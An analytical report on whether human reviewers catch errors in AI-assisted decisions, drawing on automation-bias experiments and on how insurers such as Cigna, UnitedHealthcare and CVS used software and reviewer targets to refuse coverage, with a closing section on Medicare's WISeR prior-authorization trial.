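The insurer could tell the careful reviewer from the random one by having an independent clinician recheck 100 of each reviewer's overrides. She would find about 68 of the careful reviewer's overrides justified, but only about eight of the random reviewer's. To estimate the catch rate, she would also have to recheck refusals that the reviewers let stand, because these include the errors they missed. Of the refusals left standing, only 4% of the careful reviewer's and 8% of the random reviewer's would be wrong, so she would need a much larger sample.

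The insurer could instead slip files with known errors into the queue. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

Planners without such measurements sometimes assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that flags possible errors for staff to check in cases from SNAP, the American food-aid programme. It assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. If they corrected only half, the same number of checks would fix over a third fewer errors.

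### Experiments with predictive scores

Before language models became common, most research on this question used predictive models that gave people a score or a short recommendation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, citizens saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded there was no sign of automation bias.

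This finding is narrower than it sounds, because someone who accepts every prediction, regardless of its source, shows no automation bias by this measure but catches no errors.

The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants did the same with human advice. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found neither effect. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because a scandal had just broken over an algorithm that Dutch authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud.

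Selective adherence would be hard to see in an insurer's statistics. A reviewer might catch 60% of wrongful refusals for most patients but 30% for a minority, and the insurer would notice the difference only if it calculated the rate for each group separately.

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that predicted whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. A technical fault fed wrong data into some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 reports.

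The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as more than half of the underscored reports they investigated in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The reports with the highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They investigated 57% of the reports that had the label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all labelled reports.

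De-Arteaga and colleagues could not run a controlled trial, and many of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong. The corrected score is also only the model's estimate, so a worker who departed from a faulty score may still have been wrong about the child. But the workers were trained staff making real decisions, which is rare in laboratory studies.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a different kind of error, discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they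 chose people who had performed well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

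Yet the participants often went against the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Like the random reviewer in the example above, the participants rejected plenty of advice but were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice.

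The paper also concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Its regressions give little support for this, since participants' preferences affected their choices about equally with either AI or with none. The experiment also involved small payments and strangers, and a medical reviewer looking for an overlooked symptom has a more definite error to find than someone looking for bias in a grade.

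Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by a fairly small margin (Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was −0.23). Working together improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened results when the AI was better.

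### Experiments with language models

Results from bare scores may no longer apply to language models, which can answer in fluent prose and cite sources. A trial with benefits caseworkers is close to health financing because it used the eligibility rules of a public programme. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

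| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions led them to give up answers they would have gotten right. On the easiest questions, which caseworkers mostly answered correctly without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

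Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, compared with 22% for those who worked alone. Copying every suggestion would have produced a score of 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" because caseworkers' results stop improving as the chatbot gets better. The same group can therefore both overtrust and undertrust software, depending on the question.

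The researchers made the test hard on purpose and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. These caseworkers help people apply for a dozen or more programmes but do not decide who qualifies. An insurer's specialist reviewers might therefore resist more of the wrong suggestions.

Reviewing requests for default judgments in court is even more like checking a claim against a coverage rule. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and someone has to check whether the papers meet each legal requirement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right. Overall, its correct advice helped them more than its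 wrong advice hurt them. This is probably the best evidence that a reviewer who has the documents can catch most of the software's errors, though court filings are tidier than a patient's medical history.

Doctors did less well in the study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an AI tool that searches and cites medical texts. They judged whether the citations supported the tool's answer, then gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

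The average conceals what happened when the tool was wrong. The published counts imply that this was so in 92 of the 736 decisions:

- In 44 of them, the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of these physicians reached the right answer.
- In the other 48, the physician had been right. In 31 she kept her answer, and in 17 she gave it up.

The physicians caught the tool's error in 31 of 92 cases, or about a third. On the same questions, they had been right 52% of the time before they saw the tool's answer. When the tool was right, it raised their accuracy from 73% to 90%.

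Deference was the smaller part of the problem, because 44 of the 61 errors that physicians missed were on questions they could not answer themselves. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would do little about those 44 errors. The tool ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. Newer models would make fewer errors, but physicians might find the remaining ones just as hard to spot.

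The older pattern also holds when researchers pool the newer experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI systems did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the review, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

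These averages aren't enough to decide how an insurer should arrange its reviews. The experiments differ widely in their tasks and outcomes, and some measure speed or creative quality. Those that measure accuracy usually count every mistake equally, but wrongly refusing treatment generally does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

### What the reviewer can see

The Allegheny workers could catch bad scores partly because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the data behind the score were wrong. They had also done the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions mattered, though they could not test each one. They wonder whether newer staff, trained with the score from the start, would do as well.

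An insurer's reviewer usually has no phone call to draw on, but access to the scanned notes would give her a similar independent check.

Adding an explanation is a less reliable solution. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Its advice made them less accurate, and visual explanations of its reasoning did not fix this. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but that result compares average performance with and without AI. An explanation can raise the average by making correct advice more convincing while also making wrong advice harder to reject.

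Citations had roughly this effect on the dermatology physicians. When the tool was wrong and they saw no support for its answer in the cited sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only eight of 23 (35%). The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been more confusing anyway. The risk for insurers is that a letter refusing a scan can look well supported because it accurately quotes "two weeks of physiotherapy" from the notes, even though another page shows that the patient qualifies.

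Showing reviewers the evidence without a recommendation may be safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people checking facts with an AI assistant on questions where the AI was unsure. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered and the search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not a meaningful change from 61.5% without help. Other displays raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, and brought no overall gain.

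When people don't see the AI's answers, they lose the benefit of its good advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's top answers gained 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but on hard questions they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Others worked through smaller sub-questions without seeing its answers. They showed less sign of relying on the AI too much, but scored 25.1 points lower than the first group on questions it had got right.

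For the MRI request, an insurer could have the software find every passage about nerve symptoms and show the nurse those pages without proposing a decision. This would help only if the software found the right pages, so she would still need the full file.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Green proposes that reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the algorithm's. This ought to help, because they then have a decision of their own to defend, but the evidence is limited. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, and neither clearly beat the AI alone. This result concerns overall accuracy and does not show which order helps people catch errors.

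In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their own estimate across an important threshold, 25%, to the AI's side. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so the paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560).

That rate is less reassuring than it looks next to the dermatology result, because the two studies use different totals. The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, where nobody had a correct judgment to abandon. Calculated the same way, the dermatology physicians' rate would be 17 out of 736, or about 2%, even though they abandoned a correct judgment in 35% of the cases where they could. Comparisons between such studies should use how often people resisted wrong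 advice when they had the chance, which many headline figures don't show.

Having reviewers decide first takes more time, since they must read the whole file before the software can help. But if the insurer stores both the reviewer's first decision and her final one, it can see when she changed her mind and have someone check whether she was right to.

### Too little time and too few errors

Time pressure is central to the complaint about ten-second signatures, but the evidence on its effects is fairly weak. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, hurried experts gave up correct judgments no more often than unhurried ones, but their errors were larger. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests. Both findings are hard to apply to a physician with 50 refusals waiting,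 who may not have time to form a judgment at all.

The number of errors left to find probably matters more as software improves. The careful reviewer in the earlier example catches half of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 2% of the right ones. If she keeps those habits while the software gets better, her work eventually adds more errors than it removes:

| Wrong refusals among 10,000 | Errors she misses | Correct refusals she reverses | Total errors after review |
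|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 184 | 584 |
| 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

The general rule is that review reduces the total number of errors only if

catch rate × share of refusals that are wrong > false reversal rate × share that are right.

For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is about 3.8%. The same arithmetic may help explain why people and AI together often did worse than a strong AI alone in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

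But the break-even point holds only if a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval are equally bad. If the refusal does twice as much harm, review is worthwhile down to an error rate of about 2%. And if 13% of proposed refusals are wrong, as HHS OIG estimated, the careful reviewer would cut errors from 1,300 to 824, even counting both kinds equally.

Her catch rate is also unlikely to stay at 50%. People who search for something rare tend to miss more of it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that its tests could not measure this effect. A nurse who finds an error in every eighth file is regularly reminded to look, but one who finds an error in every two-hundredth may stop opening the notes. People also rely more on software when they hear that it is accurate, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. If an insurer tells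 its reviewers about a 99% success rate, they may catch even fewer of the remaining errors.

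## Review inside insurers that gain from refusals

An insurer often profits when its reviewer misses an algorithm's error, whereas nobody profited from missed errors in the experiments on reviewers. If a medical director signs a wrongful refusal, the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins. The insurer also sets her workload, chooses what appears on her screen and judges her performance. It can therefore weaken her review while still complying with a law that requires only her signature.

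### What a refusal is worth

The best figures on this incentive come from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal documents from CVS, UnitedHealthcare and Humana, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In October 2022, CVS estimated that refusing 225,000 inpatient admissions had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs across all its types of insurance. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs.

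That works out to about $11,100 per refusal and $76 per automated approval, which makes one refusal worth roughly 145 automated approvals. A reviewer who reversed one such refusal a week would cost CVS over half a million dollars a year, whether or not the reversals were correct. The figures do not show how many refusals were wrong. If the patients did not need the admissions, these savings are what prior authorization is meant to achieve.

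The incentive is also strong in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that some patients need after a hospital stay. In traditional Medicare, the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed sum per member, so it usually gains if a patient recovers at home instead.

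Some incentives discourage refusals. Humana warned in a training document that its public star rating suffers when Medicare's outside reviewer overturns its refusals. An insurer may also have to pay for another hospital stay if a patient goes home too soon. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients use less post-acute care with equal or better results, though most comparisons use data from 2018 or earlier.

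### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system is a rule-matching program, although people often cite it as an example of AI in public debate. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses, and software compared the codes on each bill with the list. Cigna could pay matching claims automatically, while the software marked the rest for refusal and sent them to a medical director.

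Former employees told ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, that medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. These figures came from company documents, including a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled and monthly scorecards of how fast they worked. Former Cigna doctors said the listed cases were all refusals. ProPublica does not explain the calculation, but the average is presumably total handling time divided by the number of cases. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours. Because the doctors signed in batches, the average doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

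One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. That would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 10,000 hours (five years of full-time work) at five minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna also said nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but the patient may still have to pay for it.

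Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, writing that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. A doctor who checks a patient's records can still make a poor decision.

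It is unclear how many PxDx refusals were wrong, or how many claims the system approved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led its development, said the system simply gave the company a cheap way to identify claims it had a right to refuse. He argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse to cover unneeded care.

Muney's account also suggests that the expense of human review can discourage insurers from refusing small claims, a benefit that catch rates don't measure. Former executives said that processing a refusal the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, but batch signing made the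 refusals profitable, and Cigna added the test.

A rule requiring a real review would protect some patients even if reviewers never caught an error, because the insurer would pay small claims instead of examining them. Crootof and colleagues list this "friction" among the jobs of a human in the loop. The insurer would also pay for some unnecessary tests from pooled funds.

Regulators had doubts about batch signing even without an AI law. Maryland's insurance department told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's existing requirement to be objective and flexible. Some Cigna executives had the same worry, according to a former official who helped conceive the system, but the company's lawyers approved the system.

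### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, nH Predict is a predictive model. It estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. The model came from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

In one case from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a document appears to show that the model predicted a patient would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. A reviewer could have reached the same date by examining the patient's progress, so one case proves little. But it illustrates the danger of treating a prediction as a limit. Even if the model is right on average, some patients will need care for longer than it predicts, and a payer that stops coverage on the predicted day will cut off all of them.

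UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that only human reviewers can make final refusals. But journalists at STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the company set performance goals that required reviewers to keep strictly to the algorithm's recommendations. The Senate subcommittee cites this reporting but doesn't produce a company document that sets such a goal. It suggests that informal pressure on staff is unlikely to appear in official records. That is plausible, but the claim about performance goals still depends on the journalists' evidence.

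The company also disputes that nH Predict influenced admissions. According to notes by an unidentified author in a January 2022 presentation, a naviHealth coordinator uses the tool during a patient's hospital stay "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document is wrong if it suggests that the algorithm decided on admissions.

### Refusal rates at three insurers

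The Senate subcommittee also obtained the share of requests for post-acute admission that each company initially refused, a figure insurers do not have to publish. Post-acute facilities include skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy; inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy; and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who remain critically ill.

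| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare, all three types** | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **Humana, all three types** | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
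| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| **CVS, all three types** | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated here from the report's rates and request numbers for each facility type. UnitedHealthcare's combined rate rose by about 160%, although the report gives the increase as 172%.

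UnitedHealthcare refused about 74,500 requests in 2022. At its 2019 refusal rate, it would have refused about 28,500. Its overall refusal rate, across all kinds of care, barely changed over the same period, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the increase did not show in the public figures.

They are much weaker evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare began moving post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, but its refusal rate for skilled nursing had already almost tripled by 2020. The rate kept rising after naviHealth took over, which fits the suspicion that the new arrangements increased refusals. But this does not distinguish the algorithm's effect from that of naviHealth's staff, criteria and instructions.

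The other insurers make the pattern harder to explain. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet it refused a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS had the highest refusal rate for skilled nursing every year, although it started using its own model for approving these admissions only in May 2023. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate started far below its competitors' rates and ended close to them, so the company may have been adopting practices that were already common.

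The rates also don't test the main complaint about nH Predict, which is that payment for care ends too early. If UnitedHealthcare approves a patient's admission to a nursing facility and stops paying on day 17, the admission still counts as an approval. Nobody independently re-examined the refused requests, so the rates don't show how many refusals were wrong.

The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the report, and Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) described it as part of a pattern of scrutiny by Democrats. Its concerns later drew support from both parties when a Democratic and a Republican senator pressed the same three insurers for records, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Insurers could settle much of the argument by releasing data. Michelle Mello, a Stanford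 professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that they complain of being vilified but have not shared the data that would support their claims.

### Targets and discipline

Batch signing removes the reviewer's judgment openly. Performance targets can do it while leaving her formally free to disagree with the software.

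In a hypothetical case, a reviewer manages 20 patients, and a model predicts that they will need 17 days of care each, or 340 in total. Her employer tells her to keep her total within 3% of the prediction, which leaves about ten extra days. If one patient falls and needs ten more days, that uses up the allowance. She can then extend another patient's stay only by missing the target or ending someone else's stay early. The employer can still truthfully say that it never forbade her to depart from a prediction. Almost any target for agreement with a model creates the same pressure.

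Disciplining reviewers who miss the target would add to the pressure, even if managers rarely did it, because a reviewer who fears for her job is less free to use her formal authority. The Senate report gives no example of an insurer disciplining someone for missing a target, so there is better evidence for the targets than for the discipline.

CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge it partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The plan depended on the success of a programme called Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities. CVS at one point expected the programme to save $77.3 million over three years, but ended it in 2023. Under such a target, a reviewer who correctly extends a patient's stay appears to be performing poorly.

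An insurer can also increase refusals without an algorithm. In late 2021, Humana held two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each for more than 120 reviewers. The presentation for one session stressed that these hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". Humana's refusal rate for them then rose from 49.5% to 61.4%. The Senate subcommittee suggests that the emphasis on cost contributed to the increase, but it overstates the link by citing a 54% rise since 2020. Nearly half of that rise came before the sessions, and the 2022 rate was only about four percentage points above the rate in 2019, before Humana temporarily relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic.

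### Workload and what reviewers see

Reviewers need time as well as authority. In January 2019, CVS expected requests for certain procedures in the division covering its Medicare Advantage members to grow by 16% that year, and the clinical team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests. CVS was developing software to approve some of them, which could have offset the increase only if it handled enough requests before the staff left.

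An employer can also limit what a reviewer learns about a case. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool that pointed clinicians to important evidence in a patient's file and cut six to ten minutes from each review. When committee members asked whether it could introduce bias, they were told that the clinician had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. That check would not reveal evidence the tool had missed, such as the MRI patient's weak foot.

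The committee also considered a model that approved some requests and sent the rest to staff. In early tests, reviews became faster and refusals increased. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians refused more often when they used the model. The minutes mention no refusals by the model itself. The increase could mean that reviews had become more accurate, or that the tool was better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve. UnitedHealthcare could have checked by asking independent clinicians to read a sample of complete files without the tool.

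Machine-written summaries carry the same risk. Mello and colleagues warn that some tools also learn from the outputs staff accept, so mistakes can feed back into the software. If a hurried reviewer accepts a summary that omits the weak foot, the tool may learn that the omission was acceptable. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a clinician assesses each complex request without an AI summary of the file and a recommendation to refuse it. This would take more time and lose the benefit of accurate advice, but it is probably sensible for insurers that cannot show their reviewers catch the software's errors.

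CVS told the investigators that its reviewers could see its software's recommendations but were not directed to read or rely on them. Judging by the experiments, the lack of such a direction is unlikely to be enough to keep the reviewers' judgment independent.

### Which mistakes the insurer counts

The employer's interests can also affect the software before a reviewer sees a case. In 2019, CVS tested a model that predicted which inpatient requests its staff would approve, so that software could approve them automatically. One setting aimed for the most automatic approvals and another for the largest savings. CVS counted it as a "mistake" when the model approved a request that its staff thought should be refused.

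| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Estimated net result for Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |
| Largest savings | 1.5% | Saving of about $3.6 million |

CVS said it then concentrated on the savings setting while still trying to automate more approvals. A company has good reason to avoid paying for unnecessary care, but the test assumed that CVS staff had judged each case correctly. If some of their refusals were wrongful, as HHS OIG found at large Medicare Advantage insurers, the model would sometimes have been right when CVS recorded a mistake. CVS first used the model for actual decisions in 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

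In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients were likely to appeal, so that the company could make "the correct decision early in the process". Correcting those refusals would help the patients. But if the company gave extra care only to cases that seemed likely to be appealed, it would neglect wrongful refusals of people too ill or confused to complain.

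### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients have sued Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth over these systems. In the UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, Medicare Advantage patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that the company used nH Predict in place of clinicians' judgment to refuse post-acute care. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on appeals.

UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, it admits that Gene Lokken, the patient whose estate leads the case, entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he had physical therapy that July. It also admits that it did not cover the services he received after its refusal. These admissions do not establish whether a clinician or the algorithm determined the outcome.

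Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* that in February 2025 the judge let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract. He dismissed most of their other claims, including several under state law that he found were overridden by federal Medicare law. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), he later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the terms in the patients' plan documents.

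The patients say those documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The case therefore depends more on who made the decisions than on how accurate nH Predict is. If the patients prove that staff simply followed the tool, they may have a good claim even if its predictions were usually right. UnitedHealth could win by showing that clinicians made the decisions themselves, even if they made many mistakes.

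On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. They include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls the order a sign that such cases are making progress. The order gives the patients access to evidence but does not decide whether their allegations are true.

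The case is still some way from a decision. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth said the court had not certified a class, so the named patients cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

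The most useful records would show how often staff extended care beyond the predicted date, what they had read before deciding, and how their managers responded. These records would be much better evidence of whether reviewers were independent than the refusal rates the Senate obtained.

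## Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors' and hospitals' bills directly, long avoided most of this conflict of interest. It seldom required prior authorization. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, it also reimbursed the regional contractors that process its claims for the cost of their reviews, so they earned nothing extra by refusing coverage.

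In January 2026, CMS began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one for each state, use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) argues that paying for each service encourages unnecessary treatment, and that Medicare Advantage insurers have used AI to reduce the problem. Unnecessary treatment can also hurt patients. The Federal Register notice *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

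The trial covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds. CMS left out emergency care and treatments where a delay could put patients at substantial risk. KFF found that Medicare spent $12.3 billion on these services nationwide in 2024, of which $10.3 billion went on skin substitutes, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The average payment for a skin substitute had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. These figures are a strong argument for checking skin substitute bills before paying them, but the financial argument for checking the other services is weaker, because they cost about $2 billion altogether.

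### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain.

1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the vendor, or to Medicare's regional contractor, which forwards them.
2. The vendor checks that the patient, the doctor and the service belong in the trial. If the request lacks basic details, such as the patient's Medicare number, the vendor dismisses it without considering medical need.
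3. The vendor's software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.
4. If the vendor approves the request, the approval lasts 120 days.
5. If the vendor refuses, it must explain why. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss it with a reviewer who has relevant specialist expertise.

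The doctor may also give the injection without requesting prior authorization. The regional contractor then holds the bill while the vendor requests the patient's records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. Prior authorization is therefore officially optional, but a doctor who skips it may never be paid.

After a request is refused, appealing is harder than resubmitting. According to a May 2026 Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026), the contractor denies any claim that follows a refused request, and Medicare's usual appeals apply to that denial. So a doctor has to provide a treatment that Medicare has already declined to cover before anyone can appeal. If the doctor won't take that risk, the patient depends on the doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

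CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refused request, and every claim for treatment already given. But the participant guide describes the review before a refusal as a medical review to "confirm that it does not meet" the coverage rules, which sounds like checking a decision the software has already proposed. The guide sets no minimum time for the review. It doesn't expressly require the clinician to open the original notes, or bar her from seeing the software's conclusion first. The trial therefore shares most of the weaknesses of the state laws, although CMS says it will audit whether decisions follow the coverage rules.

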